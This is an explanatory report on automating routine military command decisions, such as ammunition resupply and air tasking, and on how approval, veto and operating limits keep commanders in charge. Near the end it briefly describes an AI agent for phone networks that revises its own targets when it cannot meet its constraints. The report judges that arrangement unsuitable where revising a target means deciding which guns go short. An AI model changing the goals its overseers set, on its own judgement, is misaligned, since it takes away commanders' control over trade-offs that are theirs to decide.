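# Automating routine decisions in military command: how people and machines share the work

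## Command, routine decisions and automation

Military headquarters repeatedly make many similar decisions, such as how much ammunition to send forward, which aircraft to assign to which task, and which infected computer to disconnect from the network. Since the 1960s, armed forces have built machines that prepare these decisions, and they sometimes let the machines carry them out. The subject draws on military organisation, which determines who may decide what, and on the engineering of systems in which people and computers share a task.

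An artillery battalion is what the US Army calls a fires unit, one that fires guns, rockets or missiles from the ground. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of resupplying such a unit with ammunition into four steps. First, planners forecast how much it will need, given the pace of operations, the planned fire missions and what the enemy is doing. Second, they collect status reports, known as LOGSTATs, in which each unit gives its stock, its rate of use and its expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for gaps and errors. Third, the planners check the figures, find out what the supply points hold and write the order. Finally, somebody must plan the delivery, which means finding trucks and a passable route and warning the supply point,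 the receiving battalion and any commander whose area the convoy will cross. People do much of this by voice, email and chat, and keep the figures in spreadsheets and slides.

No single person in this chain knows everything. The battalion knows its own stock, the supply point's staff know what is available there, and the operations planners know what firing is due. If two battalions want the same shells, a commander has to decide which battalion gets them.

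### Command and control

That choice is an act of command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in Australian military doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and to lead. Control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does, enough to see that orders take effect. The commander who approves the ammunition order exercises command, and the transport headquarters that follows the convoy and changes its timings exercises control. American usage combines the two. The US Defense Department's dictionary defines "command and control" as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) takes this definition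 as its starting point.

A commander's staff of officers and specialists does most of the preparatory work, such as collecting information, calculating and drafting. A student at the US Naval War College observed in *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961) that most routine matters never reached the commander, and that the staff had already sifted the problems that did, often narrowing the choice through earlier decisions. A machine that drafts an ammunition order therefore takes over work that the commander had already delegated to the staff.

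Commanders also delegate decisions to subordinates. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risks, and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. Simonetti and Tripodi trace the idea to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who preferred broad directives to detailed orders on battlefields too large for one person to direct. The German army called its version *Auftragstaktik*. NATO has since made mission command its overarching philosophy, though Hepworth and colleagues note that Western armies differ considerably in how far they practise it.

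Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. In the resupply case, it might read, "Keep the guns firing in support of the river crossing until the second brigade is across, and accept shortages elsewhere." A transport officer who finds the main road blocked can then divert trucks from another unit without asking, because the intent gives priority to supplying the guns.

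The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described what commanders and staffs do as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and US Marine Corps doctrine uses the loop to describe command and control as a whole. For the battalion, observing means gathering the stock reports. Orienting means working out how many hours of firing remain and whether that is enough for what is coming. Deciding means choosing how much to send and from where, and acting means giving the order and sending the convoy. The next stock report starts the loop again.

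### What makes a decision routine

Management theory's usual distinction between programmed and non-programmed decisions comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who set it out in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). An organisation makes a programmed decision by following a procedure it already has, whereas a non-programmed decision is so new or unstructured that somebody must think it through afresh. The university teaching note *Programmed Decisions* describes programmed decisions as repetitive, small in scope and quick to make, with the information available and the rules already fixed. Its example is deciding what to do about an employee who keeps arriving late.

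A routine decision, in this sense, is a recurring choice that a rule or method settled in advance can make, as long as the situation is of the expected kind. Resupply lends itself to such a rule. Let *S* be the battalion's stock of shells, *r* the number it expects to fire per hour, *L* the hours a delivery takes and *m* a safety margin in hours. The rule is to order when

*S* ≤ *r* × (*L* + *m*).

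Suppose the battalion fires 40 shells an hour, a delivery takes 12 hours and the staff want an 8-hour margin. The threshold is 40 × 20, or 800 shells. When stock falls to 800, the staff order 2,080 shells, the difference between 800 and three days' use (2,880). A clerk or a very simple program can do this.

Suppose the stock report again reads 800, but the river crossing has moved forward to this afternoon and the battalion will fire 120 shells an hour. Its stock will last six hours and forty minutes, and delivery still takes twelve hours. If the program still uses last week's rate of fire, it will produce the same order for 2,080 shells, and the guns will have no shells for more than five hours before the trucks arrive. Correcting the rate would not solve the problem, because no ordinary delivery can now arrive in time. Somebody has to decide whether to take shells from a neighbouring battalion,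 fire less, or send the convoy down a faster but more dangerous road.

This is an exception, a case outside the conditions for which people settled the rule. The form and the number in the stock column are the same on both days, but the operation has changed in a way the stock report does not show. Other exceptions would look just as ordinary on the page, such as a report that leaves out a battery's shells or a supply point that has promised its stock to someone else. Whoever sets up the rule therefore has to write down the conditions under which it holds and find a way to notice when they fail.

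Military writers were sorting decisions in similar ways before ships carried computers. In a lecture to the Naval War College, Simon (1957), in *Background of Decision Making*, divided decisions into routine, well-structured and heuristic ones. He also separated set-piece decisions, which leave time to plan, from decisions of encounter, which events force on people at once. The 1961 thesis reports both divisions and adds a third, from Professor W. A. Reitzel, between puzzles and difficulties. A puzzle has one right answer that calculation or staff work can find, while a difficulty has no final solution and people can only reduce it or work around it. Most real decisions contain some of each. For example, staff can calculate how long 800 shells will last, which is a puzzle, and the answer clarifies what is at stake in the difficulty of deciding which battalion should go short.

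Simon's two divisions are independent, which matters for automation. Isolating an infected computer can be as repetitive as resupplying ammunition, but it can leave only seconds for thought, whereas resupply usually leaves hours.

### Automation, autonomy and decision support

Automation means a machine does a task, or part of a decision, that a person would otherwise do. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, takes its definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a machine may replace human observation, decision or effort. Automation can therefore enter the loop at any point. In the resupply case, it might be a counter on the ammunition rack, a program that works out the order, or a driverless truck.

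Autonomy is the freedom a machine has to choose and act within set limits without further human input. A system can be highly automated but have very little autonomy. A program that orders 2,080 shells whenever stock falls to 800 automates the whole decision but chooses nothing. If the staff let the software pick the supply point, split the load and change the route, its autonomy grows. Hepworth and colleagues note that most writers therefore treat autonomy as a spectrum. The staff can restrict it with operating limits, which are the conditions of time, place, task and quantity within which the machine may act without approval. For example, they might let it order up to 2,500 shells a day from two named supply points until Sunday.

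A decision support system is software that gathers information and offers assessments or options to a person who decides. Some systems do less, such as Hepworth and colleagues' example of AI that merges sensor feeds into one picture for the commander but recommends nothing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that an AI decision support system can also automate steps that put a decision into effect, such as sending orders to units once a person has approved them. A buyer or commander therefore cannot tell from the name alone where the human decision falls.

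It is more useful to ask what a person must do before the machine acts. With the order for 2,080 shells there are three possibilities:

- Approval before action. The program drafts the order and waits, and nothing moves until an officer agrees. People often call this "human in the loop".
- Veto. The program gives notice that the order will go out in thirty minutes, and sends it unless somebody stops it in time. The common name is "human on the loop".
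- Action without either. The program sends the order at once, and the staff learn of it afterwards or when they look.

Approval and veto can look alike on a screen, since both put a draft order in front of an officer. But if the officer is asleep, busy or cut off, the trucks stay parked under approval and leave under veto. Sheridan's scale of automation has finer grades than these two.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose an arrangement of the first kind for ammunition. Software would keep a draft order up to date as stocks and fire plans changed, ready for the commander to review and send. The complete tool is only a proposal, though parts of it may be in development.

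### From shipboard computers to AI agents

In 1961 the US Navy was about to try out the Naval Tactical Data System, a set of shipboard computers, at sea. Each ship's computer gathered reports from radar, sonar and messages, stored them and exchanged selected information with other ships at intervals of less than ten seconds. The planned uses did not include automatic decisions. The Naval War College thesis concluded that a computer could make decisions that recur in the same basic form, or that people can foresee in full many months ahead, because somebody has to analyse the problem and write the program first. It also pointed out that the military had no valid scale of worth by which a program could weigh one outcome against another. Even a faster computer would need such a scale to choose between two battalions.

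Over the next two years, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory studied how naval commanders worked with "stored logic machines" (computers that hold their instructions in memory) and whether the commanders accepted automated procedures.

Automation went furthest in air defence, because aircraft and missiles left so little time to respond. Hawley and colleagues describe how the US Army's Missile Minder, which followed an earlier system of the 1950s and 1960s, recommended which unit should deal with which threat and could generate the commands itself if the operators allowed it. The Patriot missile system, fielded in the early 1980s, put decision-making logic into the weapon. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both used expert systems, which are programs built from rules that specialists have written down. Once operators switched on the automatic mode, both systems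 could engage incoming aircraft and missiles without a further command. Operators now supervised a process instead of controlling each engagement. The discussion of very fast responses covers the consequences of this change, some of which were fatal.

Current systems handle far more varied data than earlier ones. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, a decision support system that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried in August 2020, without much success. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting work, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people then did what had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That figure compares staff numbers in different settings and does not measure how good the decisions were. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters for a region or function, held licences for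 it. Ukraine and Israel have adopted their own systems and China is experimenting with others, mostly to support targeting.

AI agents, which are newer still, are programs built on an AI model that carry out a task in several steps and can use other software. In the resupply case, an agent could read the stock reports, query the supply points, compare routes and draft the order, whereas the older program only applied a formula. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that officers should direct agents as they direct subordinates, by stating their intent, while humans keep the authority and the risk because an agent cannot be held accountable for what it does. The argument draws on a hobby project in which dozens of agents search for underpriced computer hardware. The project suggests that agents can work from a stated purpose when a mistake costs a few hundred dollars.

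Access to such tools has spread quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. It had 80,000 users that month and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to the department's technology chief (DefenseScoop, 2026). At the start of September, Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, said in June that its people had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the platform's first six months. These figures cover people who have used a general office tool and the agents they have set up. No public figure shows how many command decisions machines now prepare or make.

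### Where the judgement goes

The case for automating a routine decision is that it saves time and labour and sometimes improves the result. According to the 1961 thesis, a computer's decision can be no better than one its programmers could have reached with time to think, but it can be better than one a tired officer makes under pressure. If routine work were done to a known standard, the commander would also depend less on the staff and could give more attention to supervision and direction.

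According to the thesis, commanders who rely on such a program must know, understand and approve its criteria beforehand, and must accept responsibility for the programmer's work much as they do for a subordinate's. They also cannot count on stepping in later. The thesis argued that if the purpose of automation is speed, the time allowed for a human override needs a limit, or hesitation will use up the time saved.

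Judgement may also move up the hierarchy. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that leaders who can see every unit on a screen will start directing every unit themselves instead of guiding their subordinates. They argue from history and doctrine and do not measure the effect, but the resupply rule shows how it could happen. Battalion logistics officers would lose a decision they used to make if corps headquarters fixed the safety margin for every battalion, but they would keep it if each battalion set its own margin in the same software.

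Either way, somebody chose the eight hours, probably in a quiet week, using average rates of fire and with no river crossing expected. On the afternoon of the crossing, that choice determines when the trucks leave, unless an officer notices in time that the rule no longer fits and has the authority to set it aside.

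## Choosing which decisions to automate

A decision suits automation when it recurs, someone can state its rule, and the data for the rule exist. Errors should also show quickly, the action should be reversible, and a person or system should be able to recognise exceptions. For example, a fixed safety margin for ammunition resupply works on most days but fails on the day of a river crossing. A headquarters can look for such weaknesses before it automates a decision.

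### Six tests for a decision

When a decision recurs often, it is worth the work of writing and maintaining a rule for it, and staff also build up a record they can use to check the rule. The battalion in the resupply example orders shells about every two days, so after three months its staff can compare some 40 orders with what the guns went on to fire. A whole headquarters may have to move under attack only once in a campaign, so the staff would have no record to check an automated plan against and would discover its faults during the move.

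The rule for reordering shells when stock falls to 800 can be written in one line. Nobody has such a rule for choosing which of two battalions goes short. If a programmer has to supply one, the program may end up serving whichever request arrived first, a priority that no commander chose. AI models can now do some work for which nobody has written a rule, such as condensing twenty reports into a page, but the staff can't check the page unless they can say what would make it wrong.

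A rule also needs data that a machine can read. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a scheduling program that finds two free aircraft and two free pilots for a mission. It cannot check whether the pilots hold the right qualification, because only their squadron has that record. Unless somebody asks the squadron, the program will either pass over a usable crew or assign an unqualified one.

Some errors are easy to spot. If an order asks a supply point for shells it does not hold, the staff there will probably reply within the hour. A safety margin two hours too short can go unnoticed for months, until a delivery runs late, and by then everyone trusts the rule. Staff may never notice a margin that is too generous, because the only sign of it is a pile of unused shells that another battalion could have fired.

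The harder an action is to undo, the more a headquarters needs to check it beforehand. An administrator can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop in a minute, but if the laptop held the refuelling schedule, reconnecting it does not recover the hour in which nobody could read the schedule. A commander can recall a convoy, losing the hours the trucks have already driven, but nobody can recall a shell after the gun has fired.

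Recognising exceptions is the hardest requirement for an automated system to meet. If a machine misses an exception, it handles it as an ordinary case. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers using Maven Smart System noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that tools to detect such failures automatically are mostly lacking, and that software that sorts images into categories can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

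A decision that fails one of these tests may still have parts that pass. In a choice between two battalions, for example, one such part may be counting the shells each battalion has.

### Ammunition resupply

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco choose their candidates differently. They look for work that now takes a great deal of data, coordination and staff time, and especially for the slowest, or "pacing", process, which holds up everything else. Those criteria measure how much a headquarters stands to gain, but not how soon people would notice a mistake or whether they could undo it, so the six tests are a useful check on the proposals.

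Most of the information needed for forecasting, the first of the four resupply steps, already exists. Maven Smart System holds the targets that staff have developed or are developing, and software could use these to estimate the shells required. The Army is working on a digital replacement, called LOG TAK, for the second step, collecting stock reports. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose feeding its reports into Maven, so that a change in a battalion's stock appears beside its fire plans almost immediately.

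The third step is the order. To keep a draft ready for the commander to send, software would need data on the location and condition of supplies and transport units. Maven now keeps this kind of data on artillery units.

For the fourth step, delivery, the software would use a live map of which routes are passable and how dangerous they are. It would produce a complete delivery plan in minutes, which people would review and refine. This step is modeled on companies such as UPS, FedEx and Amazon, which solve a similar scheduling problem every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or under attack. Army engineers are developing route-planning tools for those conditions, but until they work, the commercial comparison applies to scheduling and much less to route planning.

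Drafting orders for shells mostly passes the tests for automation. The orders recur, the arithmetic is simple, and a draft does no harm until somebody sends it. The weak point is the data, which are kept in individual units' records. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider this a bigger obstacle than the software. They propose no rule for deciding which units get less than they need when there are too few shells. A commander would still make that decision, and could use the hours saved to respond sooner or compare more options.

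### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Their second, much larger case is the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs military flights across a region. Each day it issues an air tasking order, which lists the missions for a 24-hour period with their aircraft, times, radio frequencies, call signs and refuelling points. Each order takes 72 hours to prepare, so the centre works on several at once. American forces first set these timings during the Vietnam War, and US doctrine still uses them. One of the two researchers repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days for a change of priority to take effect.

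The cycle begins with 12 hours of strategic guidance and ends with the flying and an assessment of the results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco focus on the work in between.

| Stage | Hours before flying | Proposed for software | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | Combine the information, keep one current list, produce slides and exports | Decisions on targets and priorities |
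| Matching weapons and aircraft to missions | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Gather what is known about available aircraft, crews, weapons and fuel | The matching and the detailed mission planning |
| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with matching | Generate the schedule and work out the effects of changes | Review and revision |
| Writing and sending the orders | 18 to 12 | Write the documents, including versions for allies | Review and approval |

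In the targeting stage, the proposal would mainly replace spreadsheets and slides with a single shared record. Headquarters often hold different copies of the target list, and someone working from an old copy may not know that a site has since moved to the no-strike list. A shared record would reduce that danger, and people would still choose every target.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave matching weapons to missions to people because they doubt that AI could do it reliably. The task depends on experience that nobody has written down as rules, and mistakes cannot be undone. Allocation is better suited to automation because, once planners have settled what each mission needs, assigning aircraft, crews and tankers is a scheduling problem with known solution methods. This stage now takes 12 to 18 hours, but they expect software to produce a schedule in minutes and people to spend a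 few hours reviewing it.

Automation might help more with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before flying begins. Adding a mission after that takes an aircraft from another mission. That mission may then need a different escort and a new time with a tanker, which affects other aircraft. Planners seldom have time to work through all these changes, but a program could do so and show them a few workable options.

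Like the ammunition tool, this has been proposed but not fielded. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list newer Air Force planning tools, but believe only one, the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite, works with live data in real operations centres. Their figure of 12 to 18 hours for allocation comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, although a 2024 Air Force manual gives similar timings for the whole cycle. The forecast of a few hours is a judgement based on an analogy with delivery companies, and nobody has tested it in a trial.

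### Twenty people and two thousand

Both proposals also rely on Maven Smart System's achievements, above all the claim that 20 people did work that took 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Probasco made this comparison in a 2024 study, writing that the XVIII Airborne Corps had shown it could use Maven to match the performance of the 2003 "time-critical targeting cell", which dealt with urgent targets. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

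The study is about how the corps and its contractors built the software. It is based mainly on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and one exercise that the researchers watched. Probasco gives no definition of performance, count of decisions or error rate to support the comparison, and does not explain who the two thousand were.

The 2,000 probably refers to everyone in the Combined Air Operations Center, which included the cell for urgent targets. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the 2003 invasion, describes that cell as a team of 25. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) puts the staff of the whole centre at 1,966 on 21 March, up from 672 before the war.

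Those people did far more than deal with urgent targets. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Shock air forces hit Iraq*, the centre planned and directed the entire coalition air campaign. In the 720 hours that the statistical report covers, aircraft flew 41,404 sorties, or individual flights, including more than 6,000 by Air Force tankers. Only 156 missions were against the most urgent category of target, and another 686 were against other targets that the centre attacked with the same tools.

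The corps's cell had 20 people, compared with 25 in the centre's cell and 1,966 in the whole centre. Neither comparison is quite fair. The 25 had to work with the centre's other planners before any attack went ahead, so some of those planners should be counted. The corps's 20 also had help from outside the cell, since at least 21 companies took part in developing the software. A sound comparison would take a single task and count everyone who contributed to it in each case. The saving might still be large, but these sources do not establish that it was a hundredfold.

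Another difference is that the 2003 team worked in a war, while the corps worked in a series of exercises that progressed from simulations to live firing at practice targets. Sources also disagree on the date of the achievement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 2022, but *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, assigns it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

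Even a fair headcount would not show whether the decisions were good. Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, reported that the 2003 team estimated the danger to civilians before a strike and then looked for ways to reduce it. Twenty people with better information might do this more carefully, or they might have less time for it. The headcount would be the same in both cases. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement, but gives no data on either.

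The corps itself was more reserved. Its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the system a "C", according to *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. MeriTalk (2024) reports that Cogbill gave a speech on the same subject on 21 August 2024, the month Probasco's study came out. One officer's grade is weak evidence, though he had no obvious reason to mark the system down.

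Probasco also reports that Army leaders want firing units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Whether that is enough time depends on what they have to check, which cannot be inferred from a ratio of staff numbers.

### Comparing expected costs

If a headquarters knows how often people and machines make mistakes, it can weigh the machine's errors against the time that people take. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) provides a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It considers how common failures are, how often each detector misses one or raises a false alarm, and how much benefit or harm results from right and wrong decisions. The better choice is the one with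 the higher expected value, meaning the average result over many cases.

A simplified version uses a single error rate and adds a cost for delay. Let *e* be the error rate, *C* the cost of an error and *D* the cost of the delay, with M for the machine and H for the human. The headquarters should automate when

*e*(M) × *C* + *D*(M) < *e*(H) × *C* + *D*(H).

In an example with invented numbers, a program gets 4% of supply orders wrong and an officer gets 2% wrong. The officer takes 20 minutes over each order, the program takes almost no time, and each minute of delay counts as 1 unit of harm.

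| Cost of an error | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 + 0 = 12 | 6 + 20 = 26 |
| 1,000 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| 3,000 | 120 + 0 = 120 | 60 + 20 = 80 |

The program is the better choice when an error does 300 units of harm, even though it makes twice as many mistakes as the officer, but the officer is worth waiting for when an error does 3,000. The two are equally good at 1,000 units, which is the harm from the officer's delay divided by the difference in error rates, or 20 ÷ 0.02. Each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm, so the officer is worth waiting for only if an average error does more harm than about 17 hours of delay.

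The 20 minutes matter only if they hold something up. If the trucks cannot leave until dark and the officer finishes by noon, the 20 minutes delay nothing, and the officer is the better choice whatever harm an error would do. This is a good reason to look for the slowest process in an operation, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do, because time saved anywhere else may not shorten the operation.

A single error rate can also mislead, which is why Sheridan and Parasuraman separate misses from false alarms. Suppose that network defenders receive 100 alerts, of which 10 concern infected computers. A program misses one infection and isolates three healthy computers, while an analyst misses two infections and isolates no healthy computers. Their error rates are again 4% and 2%. If a missed infection does 5,000 units of harm and a needless isolation does 50, the program's errors do 5,150 units of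 harm and the analyst's do 10,000, so the program does better even without counting the analyst's time.

### Where the calculation can mislead

People will disagree about how much harm an error does. The officer responsible for the guns may rate a late delivery at 5,000, and the officer responsible for the trucks at 500. For the calculation, they need to agree only on whether the figure is above or below 1,000. Here they do not, so a commander has to decide. Somebody must settle such values before a program can act by itself, a difficulty that the Naval War College thesis raised in 1961.

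The error rates may be just as uncertain. If the program's true rate is 3%, the break-even cost rises to 2,000, and if it is 6%, the cost falls to 500. The battalion's 40 orders in three months would contain an average of 1.6 errors at a 4% rate and 0.8 at a 2% rate. One battalion cannot tell the two rates apart in that time, so several would have to pool their records.

Averages also mislead when a program fails most often on the days when errors do the most harm. Suppose the program is wrong 1% of the time on 95 days in every 100, and 61% of the time on the other five, when the operation changes. Its average error rate is still 4%. Suppose also that an error causes a loss of 300 on ordinary days and 3,000 on the unusual ones, for an average of 435. Multiplying the averages gives the program an expected loss of about 17 per order, against about 29 for the officer, which favours automation.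 Calculating the two kinds of day separately gives the program about 94 and leaves the officer at 29.

If the staff can recognise the five unusual days, they can give those to the officer and let the program handle the other 95. The expected cost drops to about 7, lower than with either the program or the officer alone. That gain depends entirely on the staff noticing in time that a day is unusual.

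Errors may also occur together. Suppose ten battalions use the program and each places one order a day. If the errors are independent, three or more battalions will receive a wrong order on the same day about six times in 1,000 days. If every error comes from a shared fault, such as an outdated map, all ten will receive one together on 40 days in 1,000. The average number of errors is the same in both cases. But a battalion that runs short cannot borrow from neighbours that have also run short, so an estimate of the harm from a single wrong order is too low for a shared failure. Human clerks can share a bad map too, so replacing them with a program makes matters worse only when the clerks would have made their mistakes separately.

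Small decisions can also commit a commander to a large one. When a program sends a single truckload of shells to the west bank of a river, the order may do little harm if it is a mistake. After several such orders, though, most of the trucks and ammunition are in the west, and a commander who meant to cross in the east must postpone the attack or change the plan. The air tasking cycle has a similar problem when planners assign aircraft and tankers a day or more ahead and a later change to one assignment affects others. Judging the harm an error could do should therefore include the options that the decision closes off. Operating limits can help if they cover the running total as well as each order, for example by requiring approval before the program commits the last third of the trucks.

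Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A commander who could not survive one large loss may reasonably prefer the arrangement with the smaller worst loss, even if its average loss is higher.

### Staff work

Much of what a headquarters produces has no error rate to put into a formula. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) describes the Pentagon officials who draft papers, prepare briefings and coordinate between offices, and whose work has changed little since 1956. Canter, who has done this job in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence community, is confident that agencies can automate much of it and make better decisions as a result.

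Canter divides the work into five stages: a requirement arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and someone follows it through. Some requirements recur every year in a fixed form, and others begin as a half-formed spoken request. Sending an annual request to the right office passes all six tests, since a misdirected request soon comes back and someone can redirect it. Analysing an unfamiliar problem fails several. A paper that omits the best option can look as finished as one that includes it, and people may not notice the omission for years, if ever.

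The hopes in this field rest largely on such differences between tasks. Canter argues that bureaucratic and automated procedures both work best when the work is predictable and the data are good, and that it is useful to ask where to automate. Automating too little may leave an agency satisfied with outdated procedures, while automating too much may weaken its staff's critical thinking and make it lose track of which person is accountable.

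There is still little evidence that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite research in which people who handed more of their thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. This correlation could mean that the tools weaken the skill, or that people who are worse at critical thinking rely more on the tools.

Canter also worries about uneven automation, because teams that depend on each other may end up working at very different speeds. The Army's artillery already has a version of this problem. Maven has made it faster to plan and order fire, so the guns can use up their shells sooner, while the resupply staff still work with spreadsheets and phone calls. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose ammunition as a case study partly for that reason.

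They also expect pressure to cut staff and shorten deadlines once software has sped up part of a process, even where the remaining judgements take as long as before. A headquarters that cuts the planners who used to work out ammunition orders by hand needs fewer staff in an ordinary week. But when the software fails, or the river crossing moves forward to the afternoon, fewer people can see that an order is wrong and write another.

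## Giving people and machines the mission information they need

Suppose an automated resupply rule fails during a river crossing because the program still uses last week's rate of fire. The new rate is probably in the fire plan, but nobody has connected the plan to the program. Whoever automates a routine decision has to make many such connections and decide in what form each piece of mission-specific information reaches the machine and the people who supervise it.

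### What a decision needs from the mission

Staffs already write down most of what a routine decision needs, though they spread it over several documents and write it for human readers.

| Need | In the resupply case | Where staffs write it | Form in a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the guns firing during the crossing | Commander's intent | Constraints and triggers, with the rest kept as text |
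| Priorities | Guns at the crossing come first | Priority lists | Weight |
| Prohibitions | No heavy vehicles on narrow roads | Standing orders | Hard constraint |
| Resources | Shells, trucks, drivers | Status reports | Data field |
| Current situation | Rate of fire, state of the roads | Answers to information requirements | Data field |
| Deadlines | Shells must arrive before the crossing begins | The operation order | Hard constraint |
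| Conditions for going back to a person | No delivery can arrive in time | Decision points, notification lists | Trigger |

A data field holds a fact, such as a number of shells. A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks it. A weight sets how much one result matters relative to another when the program cannot achieve both. A trigger is a condition that starts an action, such as an order, a warning or a question to an officer.

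Staffs' version of the trigger is the commander's critical information requirement, an item of information that the commander has identified as critical to a timely decision. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (Bolton and Prescott, 2024) recommends working backwards from the decisions a commander expects to face, and writing each one in the form "if, and, then". The "if" covers requirements about the enemy and the surroundings, the "and" covers those about friendly forces, and the "then" names the decision. For the battalion, a line might read: if enemy fire closes the main road, and an escorted transport company is free, then consider the eastern road.

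A program could test both conditions every minute. But Bolton and Prescott leave the timing of the decision to the commander, and want the staff to alert the higher headquarters when a decision exceeds the commander's authority. Byerly, in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units*, likewise writes that a decision point shows when a decision is due but does not dictate what it should be. A software trigger therefore has to specify something that staff officers can leave to custom, namely whether the program acts, asks or only notifies, and whom it asks or notifies. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), an advice paper from Joint Staff J7, the Pentagon's joint training staff, recommends settling even whether an email counts as notification or somebody must telephone.

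Software can already read such tables. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that drafts part of an operation order for training. The agents look up each unit's conditional actions in a decision support matrix, the table that holds the "if, and, then" lines.

Automating an existing trigger can also automate a bad practice. In *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (2025), Barron, who trains logistics officers at the US Army's Fort Irwin, describes units that report "amber" as soon as a stock falls below 90% and "red" at 70%. If red triggers an emergency delivery, soldiers drive out to deliver less than one truckload of fuel. Barron would lower the thresholds so that units use more of their stock and wait for the planned delivery. A program that kept the old thresholds would send these unnecessary deliveries sooner. The percentages also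 need a definition. For rations, 100% means three meals per soldier per day, but for ammunition the brigade has to set a basic load for each item in each battalion.

### Translating one sentence of intent

A staff might split the commander's intent for the river crossing into four phrases and enter them like this.

| Words | Form | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the guns firing" | Hard constraint | Forecast stock at the crossing never falls below 480 shells, four hours' fire at 120 an hour |
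| "in support of the river crossing" | Data field | The battalions that the fire plan assigns to the crossing |
| "until the second brigade is across" | Trigger | When the brigade reports its last unit across, ask the logistics officer for new priorities |
| "accept shortages elsewhere" | Weight, with a limit | A load for the crossing counts three times as much as a load elsewhere; no other battalion falls below 200 shells without approval |

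The figures of four hours, three times and 200 shells do not appear in the sentence. Someone on the staff has to choose them, and the commander should see them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists details that are similarly missing from plain-language requests to software that manages computing sites, such as which constraint takes precedence and how much loss in secondary aims is acceptable.

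The choice between a constraint and a weight can also affect where the program sends supplies. Suppose a truck needs four times as long to reach the crossing as to reach a battalion in the rear. In the time it takes to deliver one load worth 3 to the crossing, it could deliver four loads worth 1 each to the rear. With the weight alone, the program would supply the rear. The constraint of 480 shells prevents this, because no number of loads elsewhere can make up for breaking it.

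A hard constraint can also leave the program with no plan, as on the afternoon when no ordinary delivery could arrive in time. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes an AI agent for mobile phone networks that revises its own targets when it cannot meet every constraint, and gives a written reason. That may suit a phone network, but in the resupply case, revising the target means deciding which guns go short, so the program should report the conflict and wait.

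Prohibitions usually come from standing orders rather than the commander's intent. *ORTAC+* (2023), a language for planning missions with several vehicles, gives the example of a French officer who wants to keep large infantry vehicles off narrow roads. Instead of listing every such road and unit, the officer writes one constraint that names the vehicle type and the minimum road width. The ban then applies to any new narrow road once someone records its width.

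AI models can do some of this translation. According to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), software can extract the higher commander's intent and the stated tasks from the text of an order. The unit's own commander must judge which additional tasks are needed to achieve them. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which concerns spacecraft manoeuvres, instructs the model to extract only what the operator has stated and leave every other field blank. This is sensible because a blank field prompts a question, whereas a plausible guess may go unnoticed.

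*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested how reliably six language models could translate goals written informally by video-game testers into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. All six got more than 92% right, and the best reached 96%. Some failures came from ambiguous wording, and others from limits in how the formal model represented the game.

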